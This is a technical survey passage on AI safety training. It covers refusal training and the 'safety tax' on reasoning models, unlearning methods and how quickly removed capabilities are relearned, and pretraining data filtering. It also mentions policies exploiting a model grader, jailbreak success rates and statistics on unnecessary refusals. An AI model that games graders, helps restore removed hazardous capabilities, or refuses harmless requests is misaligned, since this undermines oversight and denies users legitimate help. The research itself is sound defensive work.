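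The reinforcement learning version scores answers that the model has just written. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four rewards, based on whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. No program can check these criteria, although the paper calls the rewards verifiable. GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines that another model wrote for each prompt, so the policy can exploit the grader's mistakes much as it can exploit a reward model's.

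### What refusal training leaves alone

Suppose that, when asked how to make a nerve agent, a model refuses 30 per cent of the time, gives correct instructions 50 per cent of the time and gives wrong ones 20 per cent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals, it refuses 99.9 per cent of the time. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 per cent consists of correct instructions, wrong ones or gibberish. A model that had never learned any chemistry would have the same loss if it refused as often.

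Training on preferences or rewards does not change this. If a reward model gives every harmful answer the same low score, RLHF's ideal policy keeps correct and wrong instructions in their original ratio of five to two. Harmless chemistry questions depend on many of the same facts, so training the model to answer them favours keeping that knowledge. Gradient steps might still damage it through shared weights, and only a direct test can show whether the capability remains.

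Refusals can return after very little training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across three sets of harmful requests, the original model answered safely 83 per cent of the time on average, and the reasoning model did so 38 per cent of the time. Training on ten safety examples raised the reasoning model's average to between 88 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset the examples came from. By the relearning test, reasoning training seems to have suppressed the model's refusals without removing them. A firm conclusion would require trying the same ten examples on a comparable model that had never learned to refuse.

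### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability a reasoning model loses through refusal training. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B with five passes over 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or DirectRefusal. Another model then judged s1.1-32B's answers to 1,000 harmful questions. The table shows percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
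|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced harmful answers much less, but it also harmed reasoning much less. Nearly half of SafeChain's 7-point loss in reasoning comes from AIME, where 10 points is three questions.

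Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their results doesn't fit this. With LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The model lost capability without becoming safer, so at least some of the damage is unnecessary.

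The training settings may account for part of the loss in reasoning. The learning rate was 0.00005, the same rate at which Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting, most of which they avoided by lowering it. Five passes over the data is also more than SFT usually needs. The experiment shows that simple refusal training can badly harm reasoning, but it does not establish how little reasoning ability a model could lose while becoming equally safe.

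### Low-rank updates

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than refusing requires. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, which trains only a small added matrix. The LoRA models became about as safe as the fully trained ones and kept nearly all their ability in mathematics, science and programming, with slight losses in a few cases. A rank of 1, the lowest possible, was enough. They plotted safety against reasoning after every pass through the training data, so the advantage does not come from a favourable choice of stopping point.

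They limit the claim to reasoning models because it failed on another kind. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between refusing harmful requests and doing well on three tests of instruction following. They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an old skill is at most proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) / (effective number of directions the old skill occupies).

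Reasoning presumably occupies many directions, so a little surplus rank does it little harm but would do more to a simpler skill that occupies fewer. However, any change to the weights needs a rank of at least 1, so the default rank of 1 leaves no surplus, and the formula predicts no damage to either kind of skill. The counterexample also involved a smaller model and different tests, so it is still unclear why LoRA failed there.

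LoRA can also seem to preserve a model's abilities when the model has learned nothing from the training. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, the model kept its reasoning ability but answered harmful requests as often as before. Five of its eight test scores were identical to its scores before the training, which suggests the training had almost no effect. With the same settings but reworded refusals, the share of safe answers rose to 98.7 per cent, and reasoning did not suffer.

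### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues reworded those refusals to test a conjecture by Huang and colleagues about why training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggested that the style of the safety reasoning may already have been familiar to the model, because another DeepSeek model wrote it. Xie and colleagues asked the model being trained to put each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words, which should make the style of any dataset familiar. When a rewrite ran on too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original text. The table gives averages for s1.1-7B after full fine-tuning, over four reasoning tests and three safety tests.

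| Safety data | Reasoning: original wording | Reasoning: reworded | Safe answers: original wording | Safe answers: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording recovered most of the reasoning lost to DirectRefusal with a small loss of safety, but even the best result was 9 points below the original model. It helped much less with STAR-1. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, rewording raised the reasoning average from 47.0 to 60.1, while the share of safe answers on the hardest safety test fell from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent. Some of the gain in reasoning may have come from weaker refusal training.

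This success is surprising because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that rephrasing documents did not reliably reduce forgetting. One likely difference is that their models were learning new facts, whereas s1.1-7B could already refuse, so most of what was unfamiliar in the data was the wording. Rewording also replaced DirectRefusal's single fixed reasoning passage with many different ones, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a familiar style from the benefit of not training on one short passage 5,000 times.

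The absolute scores also need caution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got only 19.2 per cent on MATH500 in this study, although a Qwen2.5-7B model scored over 70 per cent on similar problems in Joshi and colleagues' tests. Something about the format, or the limit of 5,000 tokens per answer, probably made these models score below their ability.

### Training on safety and reasoning together

SAVeR² tries to avoid the tax by training on harmful requests and on problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects at the same time. After a short round of SFT, it uses GRPO and calculates separate gradients for safety, g_s, and reasoning, g_r. For a small step, the effect of the safety gradient on reasoning is proportional to their dot product, so a negative product means that the step makes reasoning worse. In that case, the training program replaces the safety gradient with

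g_s − ( (g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ) × g_r.

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5. The correction removes only the part of g_s that opposes reasoning, which leaves (0, 1).

Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss of reasoning ability is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step lengths, so small steps keep it small. But the method also selects the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes less of the safety gradient. It protects only the gradient of the selected problems, so the guarantee does not extend to the problems it left out or to skills that were never in the training data.

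The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge for three DeepSeek reasoning models. The GRPO column shows scores after training with a single reward for safe answers.

| Size | Before | SFT on STAR-1 | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² also produced the safest models on average. Sun and colleagues say that it effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is true of these averages but not of every skill. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score, for example, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The gradient correction helps a little, since leaving it out lowered that model's scores by a further 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 on MATH-500. The extra practice on reasoning problems also helps and may conceal some of the tax, so a fairer baseline would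 be a model that had the same practice but no safety training.

Even plain SFT on STAR-1 lowered these models' scores by only 2 to 5 points, compared with 17 for s1.1-7B in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different models, tests and settings, and the size of the drop evidently varies between them.

### How one large search checked capability

Anyone who tries many training methods can choose those that happen to preserve capability, as long as they measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten failings, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failings, the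 agents found methods that also improved scores on a safety test they had never seen.

After each run, a separate program tested the trained model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. It disqualified the method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for any score lay entirely below the original model's interval. Human researchers proposed fixes for seven of the failings, and for three of those, none of their proposals both passed this check and improved every safety score.

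The check is still lenient, because two intervals can overlap when the scores are quite far apart. On a test of 500 questions, a model that dropped from 70 to 63 per cent would pass. The three tests also involve no long reasoning, where Huang and colleagues found the largest losses, and they do not measure unnecessary refusals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a retitled version of the paper, claims that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. This fits the evidence better than Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities.

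### Unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer may still be able to explain it. Such refusals lower the model's displayed performance without reducing its capability, but the user gets no answer either way. XSTest measures them with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. s1.1-7B answered all of these before safety training but only about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, and its refusals often repeated a stock phrase from the training data.

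R1-ACT did better, with 81 per cent answered, because its examples include harmless requests and show the model deciding that they are harmless. When Xie and colleagues trained on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful, the figure dropped to 44 per cent. A few examples can therefore teach a model to refuse without teaching it which requests to refuse.

Sun and colleagues add harmless prompts that look suspicious to the training mix, and reward the model for recognising them as safe and answering helpfully. This cut unnecessary refusals on three tests from an average of 48 per cent to 22 per cent, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 99 to 96 per cent. The original model had refused 5 per cent of the harmless prompts. The tests use deliberately misleading prompts, so the rates on everyday requests should be far lower.

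### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model further after safety training, which can make it forget to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, a Qwen model gave harmful answers to 17 per cent of harmful questions. Three versions of it, each given a different kind of reasoning training, did so for 30, 51 and 60 per cent. Harmful training data is not needed to explain the increase. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines the same problem with 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged 1.5 per cent of them, nearly all because they mentioned ricin in ordinary science questions.

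Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a theoretical account of two ways to protect refusals. The first mixes safety examples into the new training data and gives their loss a weight, λ. A larger λ brings the model closer to the desired safe behaviour, up to a limit set by how well the examples represent the original safety data. The price is a higher loss on the new task, and the increase is at most

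λ × the sum, over prompts x in both datasets, of D(x) × KL(safety answers‖task answers),

where D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. Suppose the shared prompts make up 10 per cent of that data, the two sets of answers differ by 2 nats on each, and λ is 0.5. The bound is then 0.1 nats. If the datasets have no prompts in common, it is zero, and safety costs nothing.

That conclusion follows from assuming that the model can match the desired answers on both datasets at once. The theorem therefore leaves out interference through shared weights, as does Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's mixture model. This interference is the most likely reason that training on refusals makes a model worse at mathematics.

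The second approach keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the safe model's. The safety loss can then rise by at most that distance multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, this restricted the model's learning more than the first approach did. The experiments provide little evidence about refusals, however, because they measured safety as the loss on Orca, a general collection of instructions.

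### Judges, benchmarks and one-letter answers

Direct measurements vary more than the reasoning results suggest. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA on harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified the answers. The table gives the percentage classified as harmful for the version of each model that performed best on its new task. GSM8K and Science10k require written solutions, ARC requires a single letter, and BoolQ requires true or false.

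| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and several are improvements. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then rarer again, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not identify why. A developer who stops early might therefore get a less safe model than one who trains longer, the opposite of what one would expect if refusals simply wore away.

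The two large increases, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are mostly measurement error. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation and had learned to answer everything, including the unsafe questions, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions is useless but harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety.

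The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion about safety, even when the model's answers make sense. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. The definition of safety also matters: a judge that looks for refusals found more failures than Llama Guard, because models sometimes responded to an unsafe question with harmless general information. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

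These problems also affect comparisons of remedies. SafeLoRA adjusts a LoRA update after training to bring it closer to the direction in which the original safety training moved the weights. On Science10k, it reduced Llama-3.2-1B's rate of harmful answers from 10.8 to 8.3 per cent but lowered its accuracy by 8 points. On GSM8K, it made Qwen3-8B both safer and more accurate. On ARC, it cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers from 48.7 to 5.8 per cent, but it also made the answers more coherent, so much of the apparent gain in safety may come from the model writing in full sentences again.

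## Training a capability away

Refusal training leaves a model able to do most of what it declines to do. A developer who plans to publish the weights, or who expects users to get around the refusals, may want to remove the ability itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a capability as completely removed when restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

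### Removal as a ratio of costs

To meet the standard on the relearning test, a method must produce a ratio close to 1. If a chemistry model regains its knowledge of toxins in 200 steps and a comparable model that never had it needs 10,000, the ratio is 0.02. A method that raised the relearning time from 200 steps to 2,000 would still fall far short of removal, but Google DeepMind considers partial progress useful, particularly for models whose weights stay with the developer.

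The comparison model's general training matters because models learn much of a skill from other material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small chess models on whole games but left every reply to a check out of the loss. When they later included these replies, the most advanced models learned to escape from check with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that an untrained model needed, or 3 to 8 per cent counting a short warm-up. Comparing them with an untrained model would make it seem that they already had the skill.

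### A wrapper around the old skill

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* provides early controlled evidence. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count a chosen letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared one more time than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a, which it had already learned to do, and adding one.

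Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned this shortcut. They became worse at counting a when asked, but after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve that skill again, though this made the new skill worse. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the models' internal activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a wrapper because the old skill is still present underneath it.

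Retraining on the original task restored the model's ability to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps if it had often counted b's in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if it had not. A control model, pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The abstract's claim of revival after "only a few gradient steps" is too strong for the slower case, which took two thirds as many steps as the control. In some models, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate also made the count of a's harder to read from the activations, so fine-tuning can damage the underlying capability rather than just wrap it.

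Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write simple English stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. Two of the resulting models wrote twists 12 per cent of the time, the same as a control pretrained on stories without any. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models wrote them 56 and 44 per cent of the time, and the control 31 per cent. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 81 per cent, and 44 per cent for the control. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the gap between 44 and 31 per cent would be only two stories. The training losses are better evidence, because those of the fine-tuned models fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

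Studies of larger models mostly find that a little retraining can restore a capability that was trained away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make language models resist retraining, and reports that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid them. Those figures are hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the skill. Marosi and Antal include this comparison, though only for models with up to 300 million parameters. They removed the ability to escape from check in chess in several ways, including raising the loss on it and scrambling the model's representation of it. Starting from the same level, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as these models needed to regain it.

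After the skill was unlearned by raising the loss, it came back within 12 steps of further training, even though that training still left out the replies to check. Models that had never had the skill hardly changed under the same training. The gap was smaller for other skills. For English subject-verb agreement, models that had never had the skill needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it, so relearning speed did not always reveal whether a model had once had a skill.

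### Losses that make a model worse

Most unlearning methods combine two terms. One makes the model worse on a forget set of unwanted text, and a companion term keeps it good on a retain set. The simplest version is gradient difference, one of three methods that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compare in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*:

loss = −(SFT loss on the forget set) + (SFT loss on the retain set).

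Reversing the sign of the SFT loss pushes down the score of each token in the training text. This push grows from 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 to nearly 1 when its probability is near zero, and it never stops. A model that knows nothing and assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats per token. Gradient difference, which combines the reversed loss with a retain term, can raise the loss well above that. The model may then be collapsing onto a few meaningless tokens, or it may be avoiding the right ones, which requires knowing what they are. Without the retain term, nothing counteracts the damage to other skills that use the same weights.

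Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a floor under the loss. It is DPO with a rejected answer and no preferred one:

loss = (2/β) × ln( 1 + ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^β ).

The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and its push to make an answer less probable weakens as the answer's probability falls below its level under the reference model. With β at 0.1, the push is down to 18 per cent of its original strength when the answer is ten billion times less probable. For a 100-token answer, this happens when each token's probability drops by only about a fifth. The formula does not include other text, so developers usually add a retain loss to NPO as well.

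A floor does not ensure that the model matches one retrained without the forget set. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that gradient ascent (raising the loss on the forget set) and NPO both make models forget too much. On TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, the resulting models' KL divergence from the retrained model was 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier distribution.

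Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations. For forget text, training reduces the squared distance between the activations at certain layers and a fixed random vector. For retain text, it reduces the squared distance from the original model's activations. Without this second term, a model could minimise the loss by mapping every text to the same random vector, and it would no longer be able to distinguish one text from another. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations for unwanted text to be at right angles to their original values, and also includes a term that preserves the activations for harmless text.

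A third approach, maximising entropy (MaxEnt), trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set, so it aims for 11.5 nats and no more. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) extend this to everything the developer has not chosen to keep. The model writes texts x of its own, and training lowers

λ × average of ln p(x) over those texts + (1 − λ) × SFT loss on the retain set.

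For texts of a fixed length, the first average equals the model's KL divergence from the uniform distribution minus a constant. If λ were 1, the retain term would disappear, and the model that best optimised the objective would answer every prompt with random tokens.

Like replay in SFT, a retain term mainly protects skills that its text exercises. It can also conflict with removal. *Position* (2026), a paper about the term "machine unlearning", defines unlearning as producing a model at least approximately equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. If the model also learned some ordinary chemistry from unwanted papers on toxins, the retrained model would lack that chemistry too. A method that deliberately keeps it may still be useful, but under this definition it is suppression or editing rather than unlearning.

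### Forgetting and retention scores

Lee and colleagues tested the losses on small models that could do arithmetic, trying to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt left the model with 80 per cent accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted ones. RMU did worse on both, with 62 per cent and 6.8 per cent.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to stop a model giving harmful answers while keeping its medical skills. The table gives accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and the percentage of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that produced a harmful answer. Every method below the first row included training on medical instructions.

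| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: medical | Llama-3.2-3B: jailbreaks | OLMo-2-7B: medical | OLMo-2-7B: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.9 | 18.1 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 45.0 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO on safe answers | 50.1 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful text | 47.0 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 42.1 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7 | 0.1 | 47.5 | 0.3 |

Gradient ascent eliminated harmful answers to plainly worded questions in both models, but jailbreaks still worked 26 per cent of the time on one and 42 per cent on the other. The models had evidently learned to fail on requests that looked like the forget set. Exclusive Unlearning, which does not require a list of harmful requests, stopped almost all of the jailbreaks with little or no loss of medical accuracy.

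It does this by also forgetting harmless skills outside the retain set, so Sasaki and colleagues recommend it for specialised models and not for general assistants. The test program also helped by replacing the model's output with a fixed refusal when that output was close enough to uniform, and it did the same for the gradient ascent model. The figures measure what these models displayed under attack, but not how much training it would take to bring the harmful answers back.

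### The same outputs from different weights

A model that behaves ideally after unlearning may still relearn the capability easily. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's token probabilities in both languages, until the divergence between the two models was close to zero.

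The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle when both were trained on it. A third model, also trained to match the oracle but starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three had behaved almost identically beforehand, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. If "equivalent to retraining" refers only to outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean, but it clearly fails Google DeepMind's standard. At best, unlearning losses that act on outputs can make a model match the oracle as closely as this one already did.

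Suppressing material that a model has not yet learned doesn't prevent it from learning related material later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes models that went through unlearning on unseen facts about authors. Later training still taught them other facts about those authors, although they ended with lower scores than a model without the unlearning.

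### Distilling into a fresh model

The third model suggests a way to remove a skill. Lee and colleagues first suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning loss, then use the suppressed model as a teacher and distil it into a model with random weights, using unlabelled pretraining text. When they suppress Korean with the MaxEnt loss, the teacher gives nearly uniform probabilities on Korean text, which contain almost no information about the language.

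The distilled students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The benefit of distillation depended on the teacher, and was smallest in the arithmetic test after RMU, which had left the teacher with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted one.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from damaged weights:

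starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

With α at 0, the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from scratch. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then continues until the student reaches 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or completes one pass through the pretraining data. A larger α slows relearning of the removed capability but makes distillation take longer.

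At the strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. The method adds little computing for a developer who already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run, but other developers would need most of the computing required to pretrain the model again.

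The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. In tests on removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

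### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer can avoid having to remove a capability by filtering the relevant text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed suspect terms and set aside every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The stricter of their two filters discarded all of these. In the other, a small language model reviewed the documents set aside from the data for the final stage of training and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

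"Deep Ignorance" trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering text about hazardous biology out of the training data for some of them. It tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to hazards but not directly dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test, so the paper used only questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. It also tested the models without showing the options, and there the filtered models performed at chance. The paper found no loss of general ability from the filtering.

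The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. Circuit-broken models also quickly recovered the unwanted knowledge after retraining on harmless, ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models did not improve.

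Filtering individual tokens can work better than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost slightly on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

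Rathi and Radford also measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies measured recovery differently, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, so their filter probably let less through.

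A model that lacks a body of knowledge can still learn to decline questions about it. After refusal training, the token-filtered model, whose training data had medical tokens removed, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other requests no more often than before. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The token-filtered model distinguished poorly between two medical specialities, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

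### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this because it also impairs the model's ability to process such text. All the defences failed when the researchers combined retraining with a summary in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself, although anyone who can use the search engine could find it without the model.

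Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be rude without training on any particular text. They also failed to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately wrong biology. The models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up, perhaps because the documents had made them better at guessing answers in that field.

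It is also unclear how much retraining it would take to teach the models the missing knowledge. The 300 million tokens of retraining amount to 0.055 per cent of the pretraining tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Their models were also weak for their size, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on the full test.

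Marosi and Antal found that more capable models acquire missing skills with less training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text after filtering out 97 per cent of the material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for an unfiltered model at the same stage. When they continued training on unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. At first, 18 per cent of its Rust programs compiled, against 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13 per cent of the original amount, the figures were 37 and 41 per cent.

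The chess models had this head start because even those trained only on games in which no check ever occurred could rank the possible escapes from one. Among the legal replies, they put the move actually played first in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models with full training. They mainly lacked the rule that they had to escape. To test whether the head start was specific to the true rule, Marosi and Antal taught models a scrambled version, in which each reply stood for a different move. The scrambled version was as hard as the true rule to learn from scratch, but the models that had never trained on checks needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the true rule.

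A stricter filter would therefore also have to remove related material. When Marosi and Antal also left out related positions, in which a careless move would expose the king, the rest of the training contributed 63 per cent less to the missing skill. Leaving out random groups of positions reduced the contribution by 19 or 33 per cent. The related positions teach ordinary good play, and the equivalent for a hazardous branch of biology would be much of the biology that a developer wants to keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists such dual-use knowledge as one of the basic limits on removing capabilities selectively.

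## Penalising movement away from the original model

Several unlearning losses contain a second term that protects what the developer wants to keep. Developers can add such a term to almost any training method:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × measure of change.

Like β in RLHF, λ sets the strength of the penalty on change. The penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move, so a large enough improvement on the new task can outweigh it. The methods differ mainly in where they measure change.

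| Method | What the penalty measures | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Squared distance of the weights from their starting values | None |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | The same distance, counting influential weights more | Old data, once, before training |
| KL penalty | Divergence from the reference model's probabilities | Prompts, usually those of the new task |
| Learning without forgetting | Difference from the original model's recorded outputs | Inputs of the new task |
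| Replay | Loss on earlier training data | Old data throughout training |

### Distance between weights

Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that pulls each one towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that zero is a poor target for a model that has already learned something useful. Their alternative, L2-SP, pulls each weight w back towards its starting value w⁰:

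penalty = (α/2) × the sum, over all weights, of (w − w⁰)².

L2-SP was meant to improve accuracy on the new task, with retention only as a means to that. When an image classifier has few new examples, staying near the pretrained weights limits overfitting, and L2-SP did better than weight decay in the original experiments. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed this on one of the datasets from those experiments but found the opposite on datasets less like the pretraining images. Staying close to the old weights seems to help a new task only when that task can use the old features.

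L2-SP's weakness as a way of preserving skills is that it treats all weights alike, even though a tiny change to one weight may alter thousands of answers and a large change to another may alter none. This may be why Joshi and colleagues, and *RL's Razor* in its toy experiment, found that how far the weights moved was a poor guide to forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), multiplies each squared distance by a measure of how much the weight matters to the old task:

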